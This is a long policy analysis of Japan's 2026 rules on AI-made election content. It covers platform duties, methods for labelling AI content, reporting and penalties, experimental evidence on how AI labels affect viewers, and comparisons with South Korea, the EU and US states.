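This mitigation duty covers illegal information, false information, distorted facts and anything else that may harm the fairness of an election. It applies to sound and text as well as pictures, whether or not they were made with AI. For example, a cloned voice in a sound file needs no AI label, but a service may still have to address it.

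The article sets no dates, so YouTube or X may have reason to act on a fake before the official notice. The labelling duty does not cover attacks on candidates until then. Akinai noted that the article, like the labelling duty, applies only to elections held under the Public Offices Election Act.

It is less clear whether the duty covers a harmless picture just because it lacks an AI label. Posting the picture without a label breaks the election law, which arguably makes the post illegal information. But the internal affairs ministry's published text lists illegal information as one example of information that may harm a fair election. A company could therefore argue that the duty does not cover an unlabelled AI picture of a blue sky, because the picture does no harm.

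Platforms must reduce harm, but they can often do so without deleting anything. Hiromasa Nakano of the Centrist Reform Alliance said the measures "do not directly oblige them to remove individual pieces of content", according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's summary of Nikkei's report. It may be enough to put a warning under a video or show it lower in the feed.

### The 13 designated operators

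The minister designates operators mainly by size. One criterion is how many people post on a service in a month, according to the internal affairs ministry's draft guideline on the platform law's older duties. The 2026 law also lets the minister consider the need for election measures when designating an operator, and it keeps all existing designations.

The internal affairs ministry designated nine companies, covering 15 services, as large platform operators in April and May 2025. It added four more on 31 August 2026 (INTERNET Watch, *Ministry Adds pixiv and note to Large Platform Operators*, 2026), including Pixiv Inc. and note Inc. (KAI-YOU, *Ministry Designates Suki-Kirai.com, pixiv and note*, 2026).

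| Operator | Designated services | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Google | YouTube | April 2025 |
| LY Corporation | Yahoo! Chiebukuro (questions and answers), Yahoo! Finance, LINE OpenChat, LINE VOOM | April 2025 |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, Threads | April 2025 |
| TikTok | TikTok, TikTok Lite | April 2025 |
| X | X | April 2025 |
| Dwango | Niconico (video) | May 2025 |
| CyberAgent | Ameba Blog | May 2025 |
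| Shonan Seibu Home | Bakusai.com (message board) | May 2025 |
| Pinterest | Pinterest | May 2025 |
| Pixiv | pixiv (illustrations) | August 2026 |
| note | note (articles) | August 2026 |
| Operator of Girls Channel | Girls Channel (message board) | August 2026 |
| Operator of Suki-Kirai.com | Suki-Kirai.com (votes and comments on celebrities) | August 2026 |

The list leaves out private LINE chats because the platform law covers communication meant for the general public. The mitigation duty therefore doesn't apply to a fake that spreads through family chats or email. It also doesn't apply to companies that only make AI tools, although two of the main ways of labelling AI content depend on those companies.

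### What became of the plan for platforms to label AI content

Jiji Press reported the parties' 14 May plan to make operators label AI content, but labelling did not become mandatory. Article 27-2 doesn't mention AI, and an operator that does not label AI content breaks no specific rule.

The idea remains as advice, which the lower house committee had requested in its resolution. Nakano's examples of suitable measures were stopping payments for content that breaks a service's rules, giving priority to official websites and other reliable information, and showing warnings to users. The draft guideline that the internal affairs ministry published on 23 October 2026 includes all of these, along with the detection of AI content.

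In the draft, the ministry recommends that companies write rules on the use of AI content and give users a simple way to label it. Its advice on detecting unlabelled AI content covers only content that could harm a fair election, so it is narrower than the May plan.

The draft lists nine areas of possible measures. According to Akinai's summary, the ministry gave particular attention to how people earn money from posts. Some services pay people according to how often others watch their posts. The ministry suggests stricter screening of who can earn money this way, a notice telling viewers when an account does so, and a review of payments tied to view counts. Companies could also stop the payments. This would probably do more than a label to discourage people who make political fakes for income, but it would do little to deter someone who only wants a candidate to lose.

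The ministry suggests that platforms give prominence to election bulletins and to official information from candidates, parties and public bodies. They could also rank false information lower and attach a warning when fact-checkers consider a post probably false. The ministry also suggests that platforms show when they have checked an account holder's identity, display the country or region an account posts from, and suspend networks of automated accounts. They could also hire legal experts for the election period, open a help desk for candidates, and study the effects of their measures with academics.

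The ministry considers it inappropriate for companies to delete posts freely when other means would work, because that could restrict free expression too much. It says companies should not discriminate against particular users or opinions without good reason. It would also like them to publish their criteria in advance and tell affected users what they have done and why.

These limits leave room for large differences between services. At a ministry study group meeting on 15 October, Google, LY Corporation, Meta, TikTok and X gave different written answers on how they handle defamatory and insulting posts. X pointed to the judgement of the courts, as Akinai reported in *Five Big Social Media Companies Differ on Removing Defamation* (2026). A candidate targeted by the same false video on all five services may therefore get different responses. If a service waits for a court to rule, its response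 may come too late to help in a week-long campaign.

Public comment on the draft closed on 24 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The ministry plans to bring the final version into force on 1 March 2027. The 2026 law allows the minister to issue it before then, which would give companies some time to prepare. The minister is supposed to base any later revision on what the parties agree in their cross-party council.

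### How a service can label AI content

A service can identify an AI-made video from what the uploader says, data attached to the file, an invisible watermark or detection software, and each of these sources fails in a different way.

The simplest method is to have uploaders declare AI use. The person posting a video turns on a setting such as "made with AI", and the service shows viewers a label. YouTube has required such declarations for realistic AI content since March 2024, and TikTok and Meta have similar rules. This method fits the Japanese law well, because the person who posts the video already has a legal duty to label it. It costs the service little, and few real videos are labelled as AI-made by mistake. But a forger will leave the setting off, and a supporter who downloaded the video may not know that it was made with AI.

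Provenance data depends less on the uploader's honesty. An AI tool that follows C2PA, an industry standard for recording a file's origin, attaches a record of how it made or edited the file. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the content, and the toolmaker signs it cryptographically. When someone uploads the file, the service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the content. If both checks pass, the service can label the file without asking the uploader.

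A screenshot doesn't keep the original file's record, and many services discard attached data when they compress an upload. GMO Brand Security gave compression as the reason for the missing data in its February 2026 scan. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with this kind of data to eight social media services, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real footage. A missing record doesn't prove that an image is real or AI-made, since most ordinary photographs don't have one.

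An invisible watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the image. The AI tool makes tiny changes to the pixels in a pattern that people can't see, and a matching detector can often find the pattern even after someone has cropped or compressed the image. Google's SynthID works this way.

Watermarks have other weaknesses. A detector recognises only the watermarks it was built to find, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer can often switch watermarking off. Determined people can also damage a watermark by editing or regenerating the image. A watermark also doesn't show how much AI changed a picture, as the dispute over Olivia Reingold's rally photograph demonstrated.

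Detection software looks for traces of AI in the content itself. Its developers train a model on large numbers of real and AI-made images, and the model gives each new image a score. The service sets the score at which it shows a label. In principle this works on any file, even if a forger has removed all other signs of its origin, but the software makes mistakes and tends to get worse when new AI tools leave different traces.

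Even a detector with a low error rate can mislabel thousands of images during an election. Suppose people post a million images during a campaign and 50,000 of them are AI-made. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the AI images and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the real ones will label 45,000 images correctly and 19,000 wrongly. About three in ten of its labels will be wrong, and 5,000 AI images will go unlabelled. The platform can raise the threshold for labelling an image to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more AI images.

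False alarms matter more in politics than in most other areas. If a platform had put an official AI label on the real footage of the Centrist Reform Alliance's crowd in February 2026, the false claim that it was AI-made would have been much harder to refute. So when a label is based on detection software, cautious wording such as "may be AI-made" is better than a flat statement.

Services usually combine these methods, but the combination has not worked well so far. In 2025 the newsletter Indicator published 516 AI-made test posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the services correctly labelled only about 30 per cent of them. All of these except LinkedIn are designated services in Japan. The test came more than a year before the Japanese duty takes effect, and the companies may have improved since, but the result suggests that a voter in April 2027 should not assume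 that an unlabelled video is real.

Where a service puts its label also matters. Under its policy, YouTube usually puts the label in the expanded description, which viewers have to open, though it promises a more prominent one for sensitive subjects such as elections. In September 2024 Meta moved its label into the post's menu for content that AI had edited but not generated. Labels hidden this way may not satisfy the Japanese labelling duty. The ministry could settle the question by recommending a label that stays visible on election posts. X has relied more on Community Notes, which let users add context to misleading posts. A note appears only after enough contributors with differing views rate it helpful, which can take too long when a fake appears the night before a vote.

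### The annual report

The measures themselves carry no penalties, but Akinai pointed out that the duty to publish an annual report does. Many news reports described the platform rules as having no penalties.

Under the draft rules, a company must publish its measures and their results in a format set by the ministry. It must say which of the nine areas each measure belongs to, and the ministry would like it to give figures where possible. It must also assess itself "as critically and objectively as possible". If a company does not publish, the minister can first recommend that it comply and then order it to. A company that disobeys the order can be fined up to 100 million yen, and the person responsible can face up to a year in prison or a fine of one million yen. The minister can also demand information needed to enforce the publication duty, and a company that ignores the demand or answers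 falsely can be fined up to 500,000 yen.

A company risks a fine if it refuses to describe its measures, even if they are strong, but not if it takes weak measures and describes them honestly. One advantage of this approach is that officials can check whether a report exists and follows the format without deciding which political posts are harmful.

The timing of the reports is a bigger problem. TikTok's first report under the platform law covered the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in March 2026, and the companies had published their first reports by early June. The votes of 11 and 25 April 2027 fall in the fiscal year that ends in March 2028, so if the companies keep to the same schedule, voters might not learn what the platforms did in those elections until the spring of 2028. The reports due in 2027 would cover only the first days of the campaigns for governor. The ministry could avoid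 this delay by asking for a separate report soon after the local elections.

### Should platforms face penalties?

Japanese media questioned whether the rules would work because they carry no penalties for weak measures, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Companies have reason to do little, since staff who speak Japanese and understand election law are expensive and angry political videos keep people watching. A company that spends heavily on the problem also gains no clear advantage over a rival that doesn't.

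The ministry's monitoring of how large social media companies handle fraudulent investment advertisements that impersonate famous people gives the critics some support. In November 2026 four large companies were still not disclosing enough about the advertisements they had removed. Hisayuki Fujii, the internal affairs minister, said the ministry would keep encouraging them to improve voluntarily, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Minister Urges "Voluntary Improvement" on Impersonation Scam Ads* (2026). Fraudulent advertising should be easier to deal with than political content, because hardly anybody defends it. If encouragement produces incomplete figures on fraud, election reports may be no better, although the threat of a fine for not publishing should help.

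Furuta heard a stronger version of the criticism at a 2025 fact-checking conference in Rio de Janeiro, where the Brazilian Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes said self-regulation had failed. Furuta agrees that self-regulation alone is not enough, but he finds the Japanese draft sensible.

The best argument against penalties is that the internal affairs minister, a governing-party politician, would impose them, and the posts are often about that party or its opponents. If the minister could fine X for doing too little about false posts, X would have a reason to remove whatever it guessed the government disliked, even without an order. Yoshimasa Hayashi, then internal affairs minister, told the business magazine Toyo Keizai in September 2026 that the government could not step in to declare something misinformation. The draft guideline likewise says that officials should be cautious about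 investigating or giving guidance on a company's individual measures.

The allegations about Takaichi's camp illustrate the conflict of interest. A minister in her cabinet would have had to judge whether platforms had done enough about videos that allegedly helped her. An independent regulator would reduce this conflict, but Japan would have to create one first, and the regulator's decisions about political posts would still be controversial.

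The law has no penalties, so it depends on public pressure. In theory, voters and journalists will use the reports to criticise companies that did little. The standard format lets them compare 13 operators. People rarely leave a social network over its election policy because their friends and audiences are there, though some users and advertisers may. A candidate can hardly abandon YouTube during a campaign. Pressure from the Diet is probably more effective. The parties passed these rules after dropping the subject in 2025, and companies know that a bad election in April could bring stricter ones.

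Public pressure also requires information that outsiders can check, and Furuta's main objection to the draft is that it gives them no way to do so. A company can count how many accounts it stopped paying, but that figure doesn't show whether voters then saw less false information. The analysis of YouTube videos about the Okinawa governor's race required reporters from six regional newspapers to watch the 100 most popular videos and a University of Tokyo researcher, Yuya Shibuya, to collect the data.

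Research on the platforms is becoming harder. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow posts on its services. TikTok told the ministry's study group that it offers its research tools in the United States, Europe and Brazil but not yet in Japan. X pointed to its public data on Community Notes and to its paid data service, which Furuta considers insufficient. Requiring platforms to give approved researchers access to data would solve much of this problem. This would be easier to defend than a penalty for weak measures, because a platform could be fined for withholding data without anyone having to judge political posts.

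The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes such a duty, and in December 2025 the EU fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. That is well over a hundred times the maximum fine for a company under the Japanese disclosure rules. Fines under the European law have caused friction between Washington and Brussels. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Nikkei had suggested Tokyo may have left out penalties to avoid the same trouble.

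Nikkei's interpretation that worry about Washington influenced the bill is plausible, because Google, Meta and X are all American and Japan depends heavily on the United States for trade and defence. But Ichiro Aisawa, one of the bill's sponsors, cited freedom of expression instead. Both motives could have led to the same text. Worry about Washington does not explain everything, though, since the Diet was willing to put American companies under a disclosure rule with fines of up to 100 million yen.

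## Whether AI labels change what viewers believe

A label is useful only if it affects the people who see it. Researchers test for an effect by showing some people a post with a label and others the same post without one, then comparing their answers.

Viewers may not notice a label. If they do, they may doubt that the pictured event happened and be less willing to share the picture. The picture may still persuade them, for example by leaving them with a worse opinion of a candidate. In the experiments published in 2025 and 2026, mostly with American and European participants, labels had a modest effect on belief and little or none on sharing.

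### Noticing the label

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans one social media post each. Every post contained a misleading AI-made image that had circulated online, and the labels were small banners under the image. Some participants said they had missed the banner at first, even though they saw only one post.

Viewers of political advertisements miss labels too. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Scott Brennen of New York University (NYU) said that many viewers did not notice the labels in an experiment he led with advertisements for invented candidates. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, a trade body, tested a mock advertisement for a mayoral candidate. Many viewers overlooked the disclaimer when it was in small type,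 according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*.

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) made their warning almost impossible to miss by showing it by itself for at least five seconds before a video started. They point out that real labels are often subtle, so warnings may work less well outside the laboratory. Article 142-5 sets no minimum size or duration, so a Japanese campaign could comply with a label much closer to the small banner than to the five-second warning.

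### Belief that the event happened

Wittenberg and colleagues ran their first experiment in October 2023 with 3,223 people and 14 posts. A label reading "AI-Generated" lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, this would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to about the 44th. A "Manipulated" label had nearly twice the effect, at 0.27 standard deviations.

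In December 2023 the researchers tested individual phrases on another 4,356 people, using 29 posts. Telling viewers that AI had generated the image reduced belief by 0.18 standard deviations on average, and telling them that someone had edited or digitally altered it reduced it by 0.12. A warning that the image "could mislead people" reduced belief by 0.14. The label that mentioned both AI and the risk of being misled reduced belief the most, by 0.34 compared with no label.

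A later experiment found a smaller benefit. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people, half in the United States and half in the European Union, to judge 24 posts. Some posts made true claims and others false ones, and half of each kind had AI-made images. The label, "AI-Generated", was in the top right corner of the image. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 per cent of the time with the label and 82.1 per cent without it, a difference of about three percentage points. The researchers had told everyone to look for false claims, so participants were probably more suspicious than people scrolling for fun, which left fewer mistakes for a label to prevent.

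Both experiments used still images. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran the video experiment closest to a Japanese election smear. They made a one-minute video in which an invented local official, John Carter, seemed to admit on a hidden camera in a bar that he had taken a bribe. One version showed an actor, and the other was a deepfake, an AI-made video that shows someone saying or doing something they never did. Some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist. Others read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

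The researchers used this material in two experiments in the United States, with 175 and 275 participants. A third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a two-minute video in which a vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. The table gives the share of participants in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
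|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real footage | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, real footage | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

The specific warning was far more effective than the small labels on still images, but about half of the people who saw it (53 per cent in the first experiment) still relied on the fake confession. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain this, because 45 to 54 per cent of warned viewers who said they thought the video was a deepfake in each experiment still cited it as a reason for thinking the person guilty. When background noise hid the confession, only 10 to 12 per cent of viewers judged Carter guilty because of the video.

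These percentages probably overstate how often voters would judge a real politician guilty because of a video they knew was fake. Carter was fictional, so participants may have taken the video as part of his story. As Clark and Lewandowsky concede, few people who watch a film decide that a character is innocent because the film is fiction. The groups were also small, with 34 to 60 people in each cell of the table.

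Spearing and colleagues tested much larger groups, with 1,250 British participants in each of two experiments. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run accident, and most then watched an AI-made witness name a local politician as the driver. The warning described the video as a deepfake and its content as "likely to be false", which is more than a Japanese label has to include. The warning lowered judgements of the politician's guilt, but participants who saw it still thought him guiltier than those who never saw the video did.

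In the second experiment, a voiceover told some viewers that the witness was a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Even combined with the warning, this cut the effect of the fake accusation by only about half. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in a story. The written briefing named no other driver, so viewers who rejected the accusation had nothing to put in its place. If this explanation is right, a candidate targeted by a fake should explain what really happened as well as point out that AI made the video.

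### Persuasion

A video can damage a politician's reputation even when viewers know it is fake. In their first experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky also asked whether Carter was suitable for a public position. On a scale from -3 to 3, where higher numbers meant less suitable, people who had seen the deepfake with a specific warning gave him 1.45 on average, compared with 0.13 from people who could not hear the confession. This experiment had no group that saw the deepfake without a warning, so it doesn't show how much the warning helped him.

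In experiments in the United States and the Netherlands, participants found deepfake videos of politicians much less believable than genuine articles, but the politicians' reputations still suffered, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are*.

Labels have done even less to make written arguments less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", some read that a human expert had written it, and some were not told who wrote it. The messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI-label and no-label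 groups differed by 0.11 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

If the label had halved the messages' effect, a sample this large would almost certainly have shown it. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well, extended to about two points in either direction. Participants had also taken in the label, since 94.6 per cent of those who saw it believed that AI had written the messages.

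But the result does not carry over easily to fake videos. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in the messages and chose policies on which few people had firm views. Their label also called the AI an expert, which may have offset any distrust. Learning that AI was involved also gives viewers a much better reason to discount a video of a bribe, which is evidence only if a camera recorded it, than an argument about college sport, which can be sound whoever wrote it.

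Two other experiments with text suggest that the "expert" label was not the only reason for the result. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that a misleading article about trickle-down economics influenced readers whether they thought its author was a human or an AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made policy articles seem less accurate but had little other effect. The Japanese rule does not cover text, so these results matter mainly for videos in which an AI double of a candidate reads out the candidate's policies. A label would probably do little to make those policies less persuasive, and it doesn't need to, because they are the candidate's own.

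### Sharing

Wittenberg and colleagues also asked participants how likely they were to share the post. The "AI-Generated" label lowered willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, but neither change was statistically significant. The label also had no clear effect on liking the post, commenting on it or looking for more information. In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI all reduced willingness to share.

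Gallegos and colleagues found no effect of labels on the sharing of their policy messages. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews recent research and likewise concludes that labels about AI origin have little effect on engagement on their own, and that labels about harm are better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

People may have good reasons to share an AI image they don't believe. Perhaps it is funny or expresses what they think of the mayor. The February video of the Centrist Reform Alliance's leaders dancing could have spread just as widely with a label. That would matter less if the label stayed on the video when people shared it and viewers understood it. But all these answers come from surveys, and what people say they would share only roughly predicts what they do share.

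### Trust in unlabelled fakes

If viewers get used to seeing labels on AI images, they may assume that an image without one is real. Fact-checking has a similar problem, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. When some false stories carry warnings, people are more likely to believe those without warnings. The effect persists after researchers explain how they chose which stories to label, according to a summary in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

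The experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues is the best test of whether AI labels do the same. One group saw no labels, another saw labels on all the AI images, and the last saw labels that were wrong a third of the time. The two groups that saw labels were more likely than the first group to believe false claims shown with ordinary photographs. They seem to have read the missing label as a sign that the claim was true.

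Labels on AI-made images might make unlabelled real pictures in the same feed more convincing, even when those pictures are used to mislead. This risk is serious in Japan, where misleading uses of real footage are common. Two of the false claims in Morihiro Ogasawara's survey after the February election involved genuine pictures of crowds, which the labelling duty does not cover.

The evidence is less clear for unlabelled AI fakes, which are the main worry about a rule without penalties. The group with faulty labels was worse at rejecting false claims with AI images than the group with correct labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people who see labels are more likely to fall for unlabelled AI images. But the faulty-label group could have done worse only because some AI images lacked a label that would have helped. To show that labelling makes people trust unlabelled AI images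 more, researchers would have to compare responses to those images in the faulty-label group with responses to the same images in the group that saw no labels.

Other results are mixed. Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they tested AI labels on news headlines, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues. In *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, a study of short-form content, a "human-made" label barely changed how viewers valued the content compared with no label. The researchers infer that viewers already assume a person made unlabelled content. If so, an unlabelled fake would benefit from that assumption with or without a labelling law.

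Even a small increase in trust in unlabelled images could cancel out the benefit of labels if few deceivers use them. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, viewers believed false claims 17.9 per cent of the time when the AI image had no label and 15.1 per cent of the time when it had one. Suppose, for illustration, that only one in ten deceptive AI images carried a label. Average belief in the false claims would fall by less than 0.3 percentage points. That gain would disappear if the labels made viewers just a third of a percentage point more likely to believe the unlabelled images.

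### Doubt about true content with a label

The same participants became less willing to believe true claims when the accompanying image had an AI label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues were testing whether labels made people think harder about each claim, but found that people used the label as a shortcut instead. Overall, the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, averaging 0.41 on a measure where zero means guesswork, compared with 0.47 for the group without labels. The difference was barely statistically significant.

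True stories with AI images were hard to find, so the researchers took images from false posts and rewrote the captions to make them true. Some of these pairings may have looked odd to participants. But Wittenberg and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment on text, in which an AI label made true headlines seem less accurate because readers assumed that AI had invented the whole story.

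If an accurate AI reconstruction of a rally that nobody filmed carries an AI label in Japan, some viewers will take the label to mean that the rally never happened.

False labels can also make viewers doubt real footage. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, telling people that the real bribe video was a deepfake made them more likely to think it was fake. Of those given this warning, 66 per cent found Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 90 per cent of those given no warning. In the third experiment, a false warning on the real video did not significantly affect either judgement. It may be harder to discredit footage of someone talking to their own camera than grainy footage from a bar, though the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

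The false claim that AI had made the footage of the Centrist Reform Alliance's crowd shows how a campaign could exploit doubts about real video. A politician caught on camera could also dismiss the real recording as a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings about deepfakes because the one they tested lowered judgements of guilt for the real video as well as the fake one.

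### The cost to an honest candidate

Brennen and his colleagues at NYU showed people advertisements for fictional candidates for county commission, a local governing body in the United States. The study had more than 1,000 participants, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Some advertisements had no label. Some had the label Florida requires, which says generative AI made all or part of the video. Others had the label Michigan requires for deceptive content, which says the video was "manipulated by technical means" and does not mention AI.

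Viewers found candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when their advertisements had a label. The effect was small and came from ratings of candidates from the viewer's own party or from no party. Viewers already rated the opposing party's candidates so low that a label made little difference.

AI labels on attack advertisements lowered viewers' ratings of the attacker but did not change their ratings of the target, Brennen told Marketplace. Without a label, viewers rated the two about equally. This may be good for the public, since it makes AI-made attacks less attractive, but it also gives attackers a reason to leave the label off or use an anonymous account.

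The political consultants' study suggests that the label itself puts viewers off. It used two versions of a mock advertisement with the same script, one made without AI and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Approval fell sharply when the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" appeared, even on the version that contained no AI. The consultants make campaign advertisements and have an interest in looser rules, and "manipulated" is a loaded word, but their result agrees with NYU's.

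Part of the penalty may reflect a general dislike of AI in politics. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports this dislike in three studies with more than 7,600 Americans. But in a trial of AI-made health advertisements for young people, *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, naming the source made no significant difference to how effective viewers thought the advertisements were.

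An honest label probably loses a Japanese candidate a little support, and there is no fine for leaving it off, which discourages compliance. But real candidates risk being found out, whereas viewers of the unlabelled advertisements in the experiments never learned that AI had made them. If a mayoral candidate's unlabelled AI-made crowd became a news story three days before the vote, the candidate could lose far more support than a label would have lost them. The American results therefore apply better to small campaigns, whose posts nobody checks, than to races for governor.

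Honest candidates can avoid the disadvantage of a label by using a drawing, which needs no label, or a real photograph. They can also reduce it by explaining why they used AI. *Unspectacular Feed* describes research by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-made news images when the publisher said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it gave a bare disclaimer or said it was saving money. Even with the privacy explanation, the AI images lowered trust in the publisher compared with photographs. For example, a candidate could write "Made with AI so that no real patients appear" under a picture of a hospital ward.

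### Japan's wording and short videos

A Japanese label must state that AI created or altered the picture, but it need not state that the scene never happened or that the picture could mislead viewers. It is therefore closest to the "AI-Generated" label that Wittenberg and colleagues tested, which slightly lowered belief and barely changed sharing.

Adding "could mislead people" would probably make the labels on deceptive images more effective. But the person who posts an image writes its label, and someone who wants to deceive voters is unlikely to volunteer that warning. Requiring the warning on a harmless picture of a blue sky would also be unfair. Leaving such warnings to platforms, as the internal affairs ministry's draft guideline does, makes more sense. Candidates can also write more than the law requires, such as "Made with AI. This scene did not happen."

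Viewers will still draw conclusions about truth from the label, despite its neutral wording. Participants told Wittenberg and colleagues that even the plain AI label helped them somewhat to judge whether a post was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms tell users an AI label is not a sign of misinformation, but they have not tested whether this works.

The finding that people miss small labels should also apply to short campaign videos in Japan. The problem may be worse there, because a viewer who swipes away after a few seconds has less time to read a caption than a study participant looking at a single post. Viewers would be more likely to notice a label that appears inside the picture from the first second.

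The finding that a warning only partly undoes the effect of a fake confession should also apply to election videos, at least in direction. The experiments used videos of one person talking for about one to two minutes, much like many campaign clips. The size of the warning's effect is less likely to be the same, because participants read the warning before the video began and knew they would have to answer questions.

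How well voters know the candidate will also matter. Spearing and colleagues think a warning may be more effective when the fake contradicts what a well-known person has said or done. Many viewers would know enough about Takaichi to compare a fake speech with what they expect of her. They may know as little about a first-time city assembly candidate as the experiments' participants knew about the fictional John Carter. The experiments may therefore be a better guide to the local elections of April 2027 than to a general election.

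The finding that honest candidates face a penalty is harder to apply to Japan. In the American experiment, the penalty depended on party loyalty, and many Japanese candidates for mayor and governor run as independents. NYU's participants did mark down candidates with no party, so independents may still face it. Japanese voters may also view AI in campaigns differently from American voters, and Wittenberg and colleagues call for tests outside the United States.

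The results on sharing are least useful for short videos. TikTok and YouTube can recommend a video to millions of people without anyone sharing it. A label that made viewers less willing to share a video might therefore barely reduce the video's audience, unless the service also recommended it less.

None of these experiments followed people through a campaign in which they saw dozens of labels. Viewers might learn what the labels mean, or they might stop noticing them. A platform could find out in April by giving randomly chosen users a larger label, or one that stays on screen throughout the video, and asking them a few days later what they remember. The ministry's draft already encourages companies to study their measures with academics, and legislators would learn more from such a test than from a count of the labels a service displayed.

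## Election labelling rules in other countries

Nobody has yet campaigned under Japan's labelling duty, so evidence on whether people obey such rules must come from other countries. South Korea, the European Union and about 30 American states also require labels on some AI content, and generally penalize violations.

| | What needs a label | Who must comply | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
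| **Japan** | Realistic AI images and videos that promote or attack a candidate | Whoever distributes them online | From the official notice to the end of polling day | None |
| **South Korea** | Realistic AI images, videos and sound used for campaigning | Anyone | Until 90 days before the vote, when a complete ban begins | Missing label: 10 million won. Breaking the ban: seven years in prison or 50 million won |
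| **European Union** | Realistic AI images, videos and sound on any subject | Whoever uses AI to make them, except for personal purposes | All year | 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| **US states with disclosure laws** | Mostly fake speech or conduct by a candidate | Campaigns and, in some states, anyone | Often only the last 60 or 90 days | Varies; $10,000 in Oregon |

### South Korea's label and ban

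Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act bans making, editing, distributing, screening or posting realistic AI sound, images or video for campaigning from 90 days before a vote until election day, even if the material is labelled. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (very roughly one million to five million yen), according to Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025). Before the 90-day period, people may use such material if they label it as AI-generated, and can face an administrative fine if they don't.

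Korean legislators first considered a rule closer to Japan's. In the 2022 presidential election, an AI avatar of the conservative candidate, Yoon Suk Yeol, gave cheeky answers to voters' questions and became popular with people in their 20s and 30s. A few months later, when Yoon was president, some of his party's local candidates used an avatar of him to fake endorsements, and the election commission could do little about it. A parliamentary committee discussed the subject in November 2023 and at first leaned towards allowing AI content with a label, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). One member, Jang Dong-hyeok, argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse. The committee then compromised on a ban near the vote and labels at other times, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of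 Political Reform Special Committee*.

The ban has the same definition problem that worried Jang, because officials still have to decide whether a video looks real. Before the 2025 presidential election, the National Election Commission told internet companies that even the slightest possibility of misunderstanding made a video unlawful, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. The Japanese exception is about as strict, since it applies only if there is no risk of confusion. But the consequences are much more serious in Korea, where a satirist whose joke might fool a few viewers risks prison rather than just having to add a label, as in Japan.

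Open Net, a digital rights group, asked South Korea's Constitutional Court to strike down the ban in October 2025. It objected that the ban covers true content, such as a reconstruction of a proven event that nobody filmed, and content made with the consent of the person shown. The ban also covers people who campaign behind an AI-made persona because they fear retaliation. The group argued that the existing offence of publishing falsehoods could deal with harmful fakes. These objections are much weaker against a labelling duty, since people could still publish all of this content with a label.

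### Enforcement before the June 2026 local elections

South Korea's election commission requested the deletion of 388 deepfake videos in the 2024 general election and 10,510 in the 2025 presidential election, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, it had made 8,832 requests by 20 May. A week later the total had reached 10,319, an increase of about 210 a day, according to Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*.

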